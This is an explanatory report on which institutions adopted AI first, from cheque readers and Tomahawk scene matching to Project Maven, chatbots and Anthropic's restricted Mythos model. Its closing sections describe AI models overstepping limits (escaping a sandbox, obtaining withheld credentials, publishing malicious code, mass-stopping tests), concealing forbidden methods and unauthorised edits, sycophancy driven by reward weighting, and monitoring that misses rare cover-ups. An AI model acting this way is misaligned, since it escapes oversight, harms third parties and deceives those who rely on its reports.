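Suppose white paper counts as 0 and ink as 1, b is zero, and the filter is two numbers, −1 and +1. The output is 0 on blank paper and inside a pen stroke, but 1 where paper changes to ink, so this filter finds the left edges of strokes. The next layer summarises neighbouring outputs, which makes small shifts in the writing matter less. Later layers combine edges into shapes and shapes into digits. The program learns the numbers in the filters from labelled examples, so nobody chooses them by hand.

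Banks were the first to use the network commercially. According to LeCun and colleagues, AT&T's cheque reader went into cash machines in Europe and the United States in 1993 and into large bank machines in 1996. By the late 1990s it read more than 10% of all American cheques. Americans then wrote very roughly 50 billion cheques a year, so it read about five billion of them.

A cheque-reading system was worth buying if it could read half the cheques with under 1% errors and pass the rest to clerks. In a test on 646 printed business cheques, AT&T's system read 82% correctly, misread 1% and referred 17% to a person. At that rate, it would misread 10,000 of every million cheques. But the person who writes a cheque and the person who deposits it both know the right amount, so one of them would probably notice an error.

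### Cameras in factories

By about 1973 Japan's Hitachi was using cameras to find the contacts on transistors so that a machine could attach wires to them. In 1977 a General Motors electronics plant began using a camera to position computer chips and reject damaged ones. A manufacturer can control the lighting and camera angle, and knows what each part should look like. This made computer vision practical in factories decades before a computer could recognise objects in an ordinary photograph, just as a tiny vocabulary had made speech recognition practical for telephone companies.

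### Matching the ground to a stored picture

The armed forces led in working out a missile's position from a picture of the ground. In the Second World War, British bomber crews compared a radar display of the landscape below with a chart by eye. By 1958 the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University was planning a digital computer to do this automatically for the US Navy's Triton missile, according to Hatch, Luber and Walker's *Fifty Years of Strike Warfare Research at the Applied Physics Laboratory*. The Triton programme ended in 1959 without producing a weapon, but that year the Air Force deployed the Mace missile, which compared radar echoes with a strip of film.

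The Navy's Tomahawk cruise missile used a camera to improve its accuracy. Its main navigation system estimated its position from its own movements, and a radar altimeter corrected the drift in these estimates by comparing the rise and fall of the ground with a stored profile. Without the camera, half the missiles would land within about 80 metres of the target, close enough for a nuclear warhead but not for a conventional one. The camera system, DSMAC, reduced this distance to about 10 metres. These figures come from the reference page *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, which says the conventional version entered service in 1986. Aviation Week's *Tomahawk Milestones* gives 1984.

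Irani and Christ, in *Image Processing for Tomahawk Scene Matching*, explain the method. Before launch, planners choose a scene on the route from a reconnaissance photograph. A computer reduces the detail, removes differences in average brightness and turns every pixel black or white. As the missile nears the scene, its camera photographs the ground, using a strobe light at night, and the onboard computer processes the picture in the same way. It then lays the picture over the stored map at every possible position and calculates the share of pixels that agree:

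M = matching pixels / all pixels

At a wrong position, about half the pixels match by chance. If the picture had 400 pixels that varied independently, a wrong position would usually get about 200 matches, give or take 10 or 20, so a position with 280 would almost certainly be right. Real pixels are not independent, because a dark roof or a pale car park covers many of them at once, so a wrong position can sometimes get the highest score.

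To guard against this, the early version of DSMAC took three pictures in a row and corrected the missile's course only if at least two of the resulting positions fitted the missile's known speed, height and orientation. A later version shifted the scores from several pictures to allow for the missile's movement, then added them. This reinforced the true matches and averaged out the accidental ones, so the system could find the right position even if no single picture showed it clearly.

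The method fails if the ground has changed too much since the reconnaissance photograph. Shadows move during the day and trees lose their leaves, so analysts had to forecast these effects for each scene and replace outdated maps. For one test scene, they expected small errors in the camera's angle and height to reduce the agreement by 2%, but it fell by 8%.

The Navy first used Tomahawks in combat in January 1991, against Iraq, and launched 288 of them during the war. The Pentagon initially reported a 98% success rate for launches, but the GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, later found that this figure did not accurately reflect how effective the missile was. An earlier GAO report, *Cruise Missiles* (1995), suggests where the figure came from. After launch, 282 of the 288 missiles (98%) went into level flight, but that does not show whether they hit their targets. The auditors also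 found that several weapons often hit the same spot, which made it hard for analysts to tell which had done the damage, and that the desert had made the missiles difficult to use. Before the missile entered service, GAO's *Defense Plans To Deploy Some Cruise Missiles Before They Are Ready* (1982) had warned that it would be unable to attack most potential targets in some regions.

The public learned of these problems because Congress had auditors with access to classified records. Their 1995 report was an unclassified version of one they had completed the previous August.

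### ImageNet and photo search

The Tomahawk's computer only had to find a place for which it already had a picture. Recognising a dog is much harder, because the program has to identify dogs it has no pictures of, in any position and against any background.

Researchers measured progress on this problem with ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs from the web. In its annual contest, programs learned from about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories and then labelled new ones. A program could make five guesses for each photograph, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next best team.

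Their network used the same basic design as AT&T's cheque reader but was far larger, with 60 million adjustable numbers. They trained it for about a week on two graphics cards made for video games. Researchers had known the principle for more than twenty years, and much of the improvement came from more labelled pictures and faster chips. The approach is called deep learning because these networks have many layers.

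Google hired the three researchers in March 2013. In May it launched a photo search tool based on the same type of network. Users could type "sunset" and find their own pictures of sunsets without having labelled them. Google's engineers said they had turned the academic research into a product in little more than six months.

Companies had also been quick to use earlier convolutional networks, and already had them in operation while the Pentagon was funding research on them. LeCun and colleagues reported in 2010 that Google was using one to find and hide faces and number plates in its street photographs, and that the Japanese company NEC was using another to track supermarket customers. Meanwhile, two teams in off-road robot experiments sponsored by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used convolutional networks to detect distant obstacles.

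### Project Maven

By 2017 the American armed forces were recording far more drone video than their analysts could watch. Katrina Manson, a journalist who has written a book about the Pentagon's response, said in an interview carried by techyes that the military sometimes analysed as little as 4% of the footage. In April 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to label objects in the videos automatically.

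Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that the first product reached the Middle East that December. The product marked people, vehicles and buildings in video from ScanEagle, a small reconnaissance drone. Even if this trial counts as operational use, the Pentagon was more than four and a half years behind Google's photo search.

Most of that delay came before the project began. According to a news report reposted by the blog Deep Blue Horizon (2017), a team of just 12 people started work in April, so they took about eight months to field the technology, only slightly longer than Google had. The Pentagon could evidently move quickly once someone decided it should. Manson adds that Maven took over an existing project that used AI to analyse satellite pictures, so another part of the government may have tried object recognition earlier in secret.

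The team did face a shortage of suitable training images. ImageNet consists mostly of photographs taken from the ground, with the main object large and clear. Drone video shows small, blurred shapes from above, often in infrared. People therefore had to label new images by hand, reportedly more than 150,000 for the first version.

Google supplied some of Maven's software. In April 2018 thousands of its employees signed a letter demanding that the company leave the project, and in June Google announced that it would not renew its contract. Palantir, a data analysis company with many government customers, later took a leading role. The protest may have slowed Maven's development, but the first version was already in the field by then, so the protest cannot explain why the Pentagon started late.

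The project then took years to spread. In a 2020 exercise in North Carolina, the software scanned satellite images and suggested a disused tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher (OODA Loop, 2024, *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven*). But in October 2022 an official blamed Congress for delaying the project's move to its permanent owners (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*). A five-year contract with Palantir in May 2024 was meant to extend the system to thousands of users at five of the military's main commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). The deputy defence secretary did not order officials to make it a "program of record", which gives it an established place in the budget, until March 2026, almost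 nine years after the project began.

In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) nevertheless treats Maven as a success. She accepts that painful contracting is an obstacle, but presents the project as evidence that soldiers and technology companies can overcome it.

Secrecy also makes computing power harder to obtain. The Pentagon cannot train a model on classified data in any commercial data centre with room for it, as a company can with its own data, the senior official James Mazol explained at a conference in September 2026. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that Mazol called computing power one of the department's biggest challenges and that the department wanted money for its own data centres.

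Maven has grown rapidly since the United States went to war with Iran in 2026. It had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September. The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*), and the Coast Guard was pursuing it in November (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*).

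These numbers overstate the use of computer vision, because many Maven users probably never look at drone video. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Maven now combines many kinds of data and also supports logistics and budgeting. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

| Capability | First known operational use | First known use by a security agency |
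|---|---|---|
| Reading printed text | *Reader's Digest*, about 1955 | US Air Force, late 1950s |
| Reading handwritten digits | Japanese post office, 1968 | Unknown |
| Positioning and checking parts | Hitachi, about 1973 | Unknown |
| Matching radar images to a stored map | US Air Force, 1959 | The same |
| Matching camera images to a stored map | US Navy, 1984–86 | The same |
| Recognising everyday objects by deep learning | Google, 2013 | US armed forces, December 2017 at the earliest |

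The armed forces were the first to adopt computer vision only for guiding missiles, which few others needed to do. Object recognition is a fairer test of who adopts first because almost everyone who takes pictures can use it, and a consumer company was first to adopt it by a clear margin.

### Errors in photo albums and drone video

Google's users also found its mistakes quickly. In June 2015, a month after the company launched Google Photos, the software developer Jacky Alciné discovered that it had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". He posted a screenshot on Twitter, and a Google engineer replied within about two hours. The company apologised and stopped the software from using the label, but the publicity did not lead to a proper fix. When the *New York Times* tested Google Photos in 2023, the service still could not find gorillas in pictures that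 contained them.

The figures for Maven's accuracy come from officials and soldiers who chose to talk to journalists. In December 2017 they told Defense One that the software had identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in its first few days in the Middle East, and about 80% of the time just over a week into the trial, after several updates. Defense One did not explain how the team had counted objects that the software missed.

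In February 2024 Bloomberg published a less favourable comparison, which the Kyiv Independent later summarised. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and only about 30% in snow. These results do not show that Maven had got worse since 2017, because finding a tank in several kinds of imagery is a different task from labelling objects in one drone's video.

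A likely reason for the poor results in snow is that much of the early training material came from the Middle East. Snow hides outlines and changes the contrast between a vehicle and the ground. The Tomahawk's planners had faced similar problems with shadows and leaves, but they knew which place the missile would photograph and could check the map beforehand. Maven's developers cannot prepare for every landscape where someone might use it.

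Other military software has failed in a similar way. In 2021 Daniel Simpson, an Air Force general, revealed that an experimental program for finding missiles had been right only about 25% of the time on images taken from an unfamiliar angle, although its confidence scores had suggested an accuracy of about 90%.

Outsiders could not have discovered any of this themselves. Alciné could see from his own photographs that Google's label was wrong, but someone on the ground in a drone's video doesn't know that the software has labelled them. At the September 2026 conference, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran, about 340 a day. Harper's account of the event includes no figure for how often the system misidentified something.

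## Large language models: from public chatbots to restricted releases

The US armed forces were more than four years behind a consumer company in using object recognition, and they were behind the general public in using chatbots. On 30 November 2022, OpenAI put ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and writes text, on a free website. The bank UBS estimated that it had about 100 million users by January 2023. OpenAI's own staff had used it before release, but there is no public evidence that any army or intelligence service had.

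Less than four years later, the AI company Anthropic gave about 50 chosen organisations, including the NSA, but not the public, access to its strongest model.

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. Speech recognisers had long used much smaller language models to estimate P(W), the probability that someone would say a given sequence of words. A large model calculates the same kind of probability, one word or part of a word at a time:

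P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

To write, the program picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats. After "The capital of France is", for example, it gives "Paris" a high probability. In a second stage of training, people compare the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to give more answers like the ones they prefer. This turns a program that continues text into one that answers questions. The same model can summarise a report, translate an email or write computer code, so almost every institution has some use for it. This makes language models an even fairer test than object recognition of which institutions adopt first.

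### Analysts and soldiers follow the public

The best-known early intelligence tool is Osiris, a chatbot the CIA developed. Bajak (2024) reported in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* that thousands of analysts across the 18 American intelligence agencies were using it by May 2024. Osiris wrote annotated summaries of unclassified material, and analysts could ask it follow-up questions.

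The CIA used companies' models for Osiris rather than building a better one of its own. Nand Mulchandani, the agency's chief technology officer, told Bajak that the models came from several companies, which he would not name. He said the agency was trying all the major models, partly because they kept overtaking one another. An agency with a stronger secret model would have had less reason to do that, although Mulchandani could hardly have mentioned one. He also declined to say whether the CIA was using such models for anything important on classified networks.

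Commercial models took time to reach classified networks. OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public in March 2023. Microsoft announced a version for top-secret networks 14 months later, and the government still had to approve it for classified work.

The armed forces moved more slowly. The US Air Force opened an experimental chatbot, NIPRGPT, to its staff in June 2024, and tens of thousands tried it within months. In December 2025 the Department of War launched GenAI.mil, a website that initially offered Google's Gemini model to the department's three million personnel. The department counted more than a million users by February 2026.

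| Users | Chatbot | Available | Time after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | ChatGPT | November 2022 | – |
| US intelligence analysts | Osiris | by May 2024 | under 18 months |
| US Air Force | NIPRGPT (a trial) | June 2024 | 18 months |
| All US defence personnel | GenAI.mil | December 2025 | 3 years |

The title of Bajak's article refers to an earlier case, from 2019, in which the contractor Rhombus Power investigated Chinese fentanyl trafficking for the Defense Intelligence Agency. It used generative AI (software that produces text, images or other content) to write summaries of evidence for possible criminal cases. The operation found twice as many companies and 400% more people involved in suspicious trade than human analysts had found alone. It is unclear how much of the increase came from generative AI, because the program also had to collect and connect the data. The case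 was only one contractor's project, and Gmail had been using a language model to suggest the ends of people's sentences since 2018. Still, it shows that at least one intelligence agency was interested in generative AI well before the boom in its use.

Security agencies are harder to compare with ordinary employers, because surveys of firms disagree widely. The consultancy McKinsey found that a third of the organisations it surveyed in 2023 were regularly using generative AI, as were 65% of those it surveyed in early 2024. The US Census Bureau, however, found that only 3.7% of American firms were using AI of any kind in September 2023, and 5.4% in February 2024. Much of the gap comes from differences in the questions and the respondents. McKinsey surveyed managers, many of them in large companies, and counted an organisation if a single department used the technology. The Census Bureau sampled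 all employers, most of which are small, and asked whether they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks.

Civil agencies also started slowly. Congress's auditors at the GAO counted 32 uses of generative AI at 11 federal agencies in 2023 and 282 in 2024. These are counts of projects rather than users, so they don't show when each agency adopted the technology. But thousands of intelligence analysts evidently had a chatbot when the typical American firm used no AI. Intelligence agencies were probably about level with large companies and well behind the individuals who had started using ChatGPT at home.

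Part of the delay was deliberate. John Beieler, who led AI work at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, told Bajak that the agencies did not want to deploy a model quickly and discover two or three years later "some emergent behavior that we did not anticipate". That risk is a reasonable argument for letting others adopt a model first.

The agencies have since begun to buy AI tools faster. At a conference in 2026, the Defense Intelligence Agency's chief AI officer said the agency could acquire new tools in weeks and sometimes days, according to GovCIO Media's *Agencies Accelerate AI Acquisition as Frontier Models Evolve*. The agencies were still behind software companies in using AI agents. Those companies had used agents to write code since 2025, while the Defense Intelligence Agency was still "laying the foundation and the pipes" and hoped to build agents within about a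 year.

### Two faults the public saw

Because the public had these chatbots early, ordinary users were among the first to see them misbehave. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and let a limited number of people try it. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, published the chatbot's confidential instructions. When he later asked the chatbot what it thought of him, it called him a threat and wrote that its rules were more important than not harming him. He posted the exchange on Twitter, and other users published similar ones. Within days Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions, because long exchanges seemed to trigger the behaviour.

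The second, subtler fault appeared after an update to the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished on 25 April 2025. Users soon noticed that the model praised almost anything they wrote, including bad business ideas and decisions to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI traced the flattery partly to a change in training. It had added a reward based on whether users clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. In simplified form, the training favoured answers with a high value of

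R + wU

where R is the score from OpenAI's existing measures of quality, U is the score from users' clicks and w is the weight OpenAI gave to the clicks. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on R and 5 on U, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. The honest answer wins if w is below 0.5, and the flattering one wins if it is higher. Nobody at OpenAI had set out to build a flatterer, so this fits the definition of an alignment failure fairly well.

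OpenAI later admitted that some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off before the launch. It released the update anyway because its measurements looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Complaints from many more users made the company act.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations that could repair important software. The model was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could use. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic restricted the release because criminals could have used the same ability to break into hospitals or power stations.

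One of its discoveries, a faulty 16-year-old line of code in FFmpeg, shows why the model worried people. FFmpeg is a free program that many other programs use to process video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the problem. Such tools typically feed a program many random inputs and wait for it to crash. But a flaw may appear only when a number in the input has one particular value. If that number can take any of about 4.3 billion (2³²) values, five million random tries have roughly a 0.1% chance of including the right one. A language model can instead read the code, work out which value would cause trouble and try it.

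Anthropic announced the programme on 7 April with 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations, most of them unnamed, also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use. After that, the price was $25 for every million tokens (words or parts of words) that the model reads and $125 for every million it writes. Reading ten million tokens and writing one million would cost $375, so permission was a much greater obstacle than money for most of those left out.

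Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks when Anthropic made its announcement. By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic was by then inviting about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries to join, and it expected other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months.

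Anthropic could not fully control who used the model. The OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news coverage in an AI incident database, states that unauthorised people got access through a contractor.

In June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, which had the same underlying abilities as a newer model, Mythos 5, but had safeguards that blocked many hacking-related requests. The full Mythos 5 remained restricted. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to such models.

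### What the NSA did with it

The NSA was one of the organisations Anthropic had not named. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 19 April, 12 days after the announcement, that the agency was using Mythos Preview. Axios relied on two unnamed sources and could not find out what the NSA was using the model for. Britain's intelligence agencies had access through the AI Security Institute.

Supporters in Congress argued for giving spy agencies early access on both security and technology grounds. Jim Himes, a Democratic congressman, told a conference in May that it would be "insane" to deny the NSA "the most capable hacking tools" (Defense One, 2026).

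In early June the *Financial Times* reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations, which means breaking into other people's computers. About six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. Curry (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, adds that they were training NSA staff and building custom applications. But Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's report, describes the model's role in offensive missions as unconfirmed.

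Later reporting suggests a more tentative use. In August the *New York Times* reported that the NSA was using versions of Mythos experimentally, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. Current and former officials said that the agency was testing the defences of American military networks and evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Finding a weakness is the first step of an attack, but an evaluation of this ability is still a trial. The two newspapers may also have been describing different offices or different months.

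| Users | First documented access to a Mythos-class model | Kind of use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first partners | weeks before 7 April 2026 | Operational |
| NSA | by 19 April | Reported as experimental in August |
| About 150 more organisations | after 2 June | Operational |
| The public | June, as Fable 5 | Operational, with safeguards |

The NSA was well ahead of the public in getting the model, a reversal of the order in 2022. It does not appear to have been ahead of the technology companies and banks, which were using the model to repair their software while the agency was apparently still experimenting. The NSA could have started first, since nobody has published the date it began. Either way, it got the model because a company chose to share it.

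### Senator Warner and the classified systems

At a hearing on 11 June, the Democratic senator Mark Warner said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours rather than weeks. He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command. Headlines and social media posts then presented his remark as confirmation from the NSA.

An unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a weaker account on 23 June. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*, the official said that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested highly sensitive government systems together. The official said Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

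An attacker who finds a vulnerability must still reach the system, exploit the flaw and avoid detection, and those steps may be much harder on a classified network. Warner's version also covers "almost all" of the systems, whereas the official spoke only of certain flaws and gave no number. Both accounts describe an authorised exercise. *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) stresses that the agencies were examining their own defences and nobody had broken in from outside.

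Neither account is easy to check. Warner was repeating what he had heard in a private briefing, and IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* notes that he was using it to argue for faster testing of models before release. The official was anonymous, and the government had a reason to avoid alarming people about its networks. The NSA declined to comment. The official's account is safer to rely on because it is more modest and separates finding a flaw from exploiting it, but Warner's may be closer to what Rudd told him.

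### Two disputes with Anthropic

While the NSA was working with Anthropic, the agency's parent, the Department of War, was trying to end dealings with the company. The department had demanded that Anthropic's Claude models be available for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass domestic surveillance and the development of autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the department moved to cut off Anthropic and force its own suppliers to do the same, calling the company a "supply-chain risk".

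Some defence officials argued that a supplier imposing such conditions might fail the military when needed. Anthropic denied this and sued, and a judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. Defense One reported that the NSA had obtained exemptions to keep working with the company. Axios noted that the military was using more of Anthropic's tools while arguing in court that they endangered national security.

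A separate dispute began on 12 June, when the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied even to foreign nationals who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company could comply only by switching off both models for everyone.

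The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets round a model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen was narrow and had uncovered only a few minor, already known flaws. It said other companies' public models could find them too. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives asked the government to lift the order, writing that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws, but "not uniquely good".

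The shutdown also affected the NSA. DiMolfetta (2026) reported the loss on 23 June in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*. The export order is a more likely cause than the dispute named in the title, and Defense One later gave it as the reason. The NSA had used Anthropic's models for months despite the supply-chain label, whereas the June order shut down Mythos 5 completely. Anthropic's older models remained available, which may be why only parts of the agency lost access.

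The government first let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, then lifted the controls on 30 June. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company promised to give federal authorities future models to test before release. An intelligence agency had temporarily lost one of the best hacking tools available because of its own government's decision, which suggests that the agency had no equally good tool of its own.

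### Government testing before release

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump signed an executive order on testing that asks developers to give the government early access to their most capable models for up to 30 days. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it because he feared it would slow American companies in their competition with China.

The news reports differ on who gets a model first. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), the 30 days of government access come before public release, and selected private companies can also have access during that period. Defense One describes up to 30 days of government access before the developer gives the model to those companies. If Defense One's account is right, government testers would get the model before any outside business, which was not clearly true of Mythos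 Preview.

The order is only partly voluntary. It directs the NSA to develop secret tests of how well AI models can hack, and the agency's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose whether to hand over a model early, but they cannot refuse the label. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that companies can neither see nor contest the test behind it. The NSA will tell them the results only "as appropriate". However, the order explicitly rules out compulsory licences for new models.

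Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported that the White House later excluded open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, from the programme. That leaves a gap, because a developer can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

The public may learn less from government tests than it used to. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, had been publishing evaluations of advanced models but was reportedly told to stop. Senator Budd wrote to two White House officials about these reports on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

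Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference that summer, "We want access to all the models." He didn't say whether any company had given the NSA an unreleased one. Defense One notes that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government system, or testing the security of classified networks with it.

OpenAI's releases at the time show that access for testing does not always lead to early use. OpenAI ran a limited preview in June 2026, then released its GPT-5.6 models to the public in July. Federal customers could not use them through its government-approved service until August. In September, the NSA's head of cybersecurity was still describing much of the benefit as yet to come. Tasks that took analysts days or weeks would become "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*).

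### Why a tester is not yet a user

The NSA could therefore be the first outside institution to examine a model and one of the last to rely on it. Testers give a model tasks to measure it, while operational users need the work done. The two can be hard to distinguish in practice. When the NSA ran Mythos against classified networks, it learned something about the model but also got a list of flaws to repair. If the agency did this every week and depended on the results, that would be operational use.

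Testing also finds different faults than customer use does. Because it is brief and involves few people, testing will usually miss rare faults that appear only under heavy use. But testers deliberately try dangerous tasks that few customers would attempt, so they may be the first to see a model misbehave while hacking.

AI models may cause real damage during testing. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 acted as though the exercise were a simulation and put a malicious software package on a public website. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The model's code stole login details from one of these systems, which belonged to a security company.

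The government may be doing much more testing than it has announced. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (6 December 2026) reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and occasionally slows them down. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime". The scrutiny went beyond the NSA's concern about encryption weaknesses that AI companies had found.

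VandeHei also wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", but he did not name them or say that the NSA had made those decisions. The order to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is one public example. If there are others, some officials have seen models that the public never will, which slightly supports the belief that the government has access to secret AI. But these would be the companies' models, and he did not report that the NSA used any of them. He could not find out why the administration keeps the reviews quiet.

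## AI developers as the first users of their own models

Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview before the NSA or any partner company had it. Developers seldom publish the date they begin using a model internally, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and faults, gives it as 24 February 2026.

Anthropic had previously let staff use a new model as soon as a version seemed ready. Mythos Preview looked so capable during training that, before letting staff use it, the company gave a small team 24 hours to check whether it might damage Anthropic's own systems. The team recommended going ahead, and staff began using an early version. Anthropic announced the model's restricted release six weeks later.

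| User | First documented access | Time after Anthropic's staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff | 24 February 2026 | – |
| First outside partners | some weeks before 7 April | under 6 weeks |
| NSA | by 19 April | under 8 weeks |
| About 150 more organisations | after 2 June | at least 14 weeks |
| The public, through the related model Fable 5 | June | just over 3 months |

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion report on the danger of misaligned behaviour, confirms that the company's staff used the model first. The length of their lead is less certain. Many partners had used the model for several weeks by 7 April, so Anthropic may have been only two or three weeks ahead of the earliest ones.

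AI developers don't release every model they build. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that in August 2026 Anthropic described a model "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" that it intended only for internal use.

### What the model did at work

Anthropic's staff relied on Mythos Preview in their work and used it heavily to write code, generate data and carry out long tasks as an agent. It worked on research, model training, security and safeguards, sometimes with a person checking in often and sometimes without. The model could use the company's computing power but could not change who had access to what.

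Those permissions still left room for serious harm. Anthropic listed six ways a misaligned model might cause it, such as leaving hidden weaknesses in code, corrupting the training data of later models or copying itself to an outside computer. It concluded that Mythos Preview had the opportunity to do most of them. The company therefore had to rely on evidence that the model would not try to cause harm, and on monitoring and security that might stop it if it did. It rated the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

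The model was less impressive as an independent researcher. In the first weeks, staff made several claims that it had delivered a major research result by itself. Anthropic investigated and found that the claims did not hold up, according to a passage quoted in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*.

### Why earlier builders did not go first

In most of the older cases, the builder had little use for its own product. IBM built a translation machine for the Air Force but had no backlog of Russian journals to read, and Rockwell built fingerprint readers but had no need to identify criminals. AT&T was an exception, because it developed keyword spotting to save its own operators time.

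Like AT&T, AI companies are well placed to be the first users of what they invent. Their staff spend much of their time writing software and running experiments, which the models do well. The companies can use a new model without waiting for a contract or a delivery, and they have a strong reason to adopt it quickly because faster research helps them build the next one.

Mythos Preview wrote code and generated data inside the company that was building later models, so a fault that nobody noticed could carry over to those models. The older technologies did not pose this danger, since a fingerprint reader played no part in designing its successor. A week before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) reported in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that they had tested Claude models as coding assistants inside an AI company and found no confirmed case of a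 model sabotaging research.

### What Anthropic's staff saw

Anthropic reported "a few dozen significant incidents" from internal use, nearly all involving early versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single test that was no longer producing useful results, and the model shut down every similar test running at the company, despite warnings to be careful. In another, it put a colleague's internal technical material on a public web page against that person's wishes. Several times it got hold of login details that staff had deliberately kept from it.

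During a safety test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a secure computer and send the researcher a message. The model escaped and emailed the researcher. It then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites, which nobody had asked it to do.

In a few cases an early version also tried to hide what it had done. It once came across the exact answer to an estimation problem by a method its instructions forbade. It then worked out its own answer without admitting this, and reasoned that the result should not be too accurate. Another time, it edited files it had no permission to change, then kept the edits out of the project's history.

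These were alignment failures rather than simple errors, at least where the model could have stayed within its limits and seemed to recognise them. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during the cover-ups and found patterns it associates with concealment and manipulation. Anthropic concluded that the model had been trying to finish its tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal.

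Anthropic said Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model so far but probably also the one that posed the greatest alignment risk. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up much more dangerous climbs. Staff gave the model harder work than its predecessors and watched it less closely, so its rare failures could do more damage.

### Why the 24-hour review missed them

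The review did not catch the worst behaviour, and Anthropic admitted that it had not understood the level of risk when it first gave the model to staff. Anthropic had some warning during training, when the model occasionally got round network restrictions and downloaded data that let it take a shortcut. The model succeeded in about 0.01% of episodes, but Anthropic did not know whether this behaviour would carry over to real work.

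The failure is partly due to how rare cover-ups are. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding tool. If the rate were exactly one in a million, testers who examined 10,000 sessions would have a 1% chance of seeing a cover-up. They would need about three million sessions for a 95% chance.

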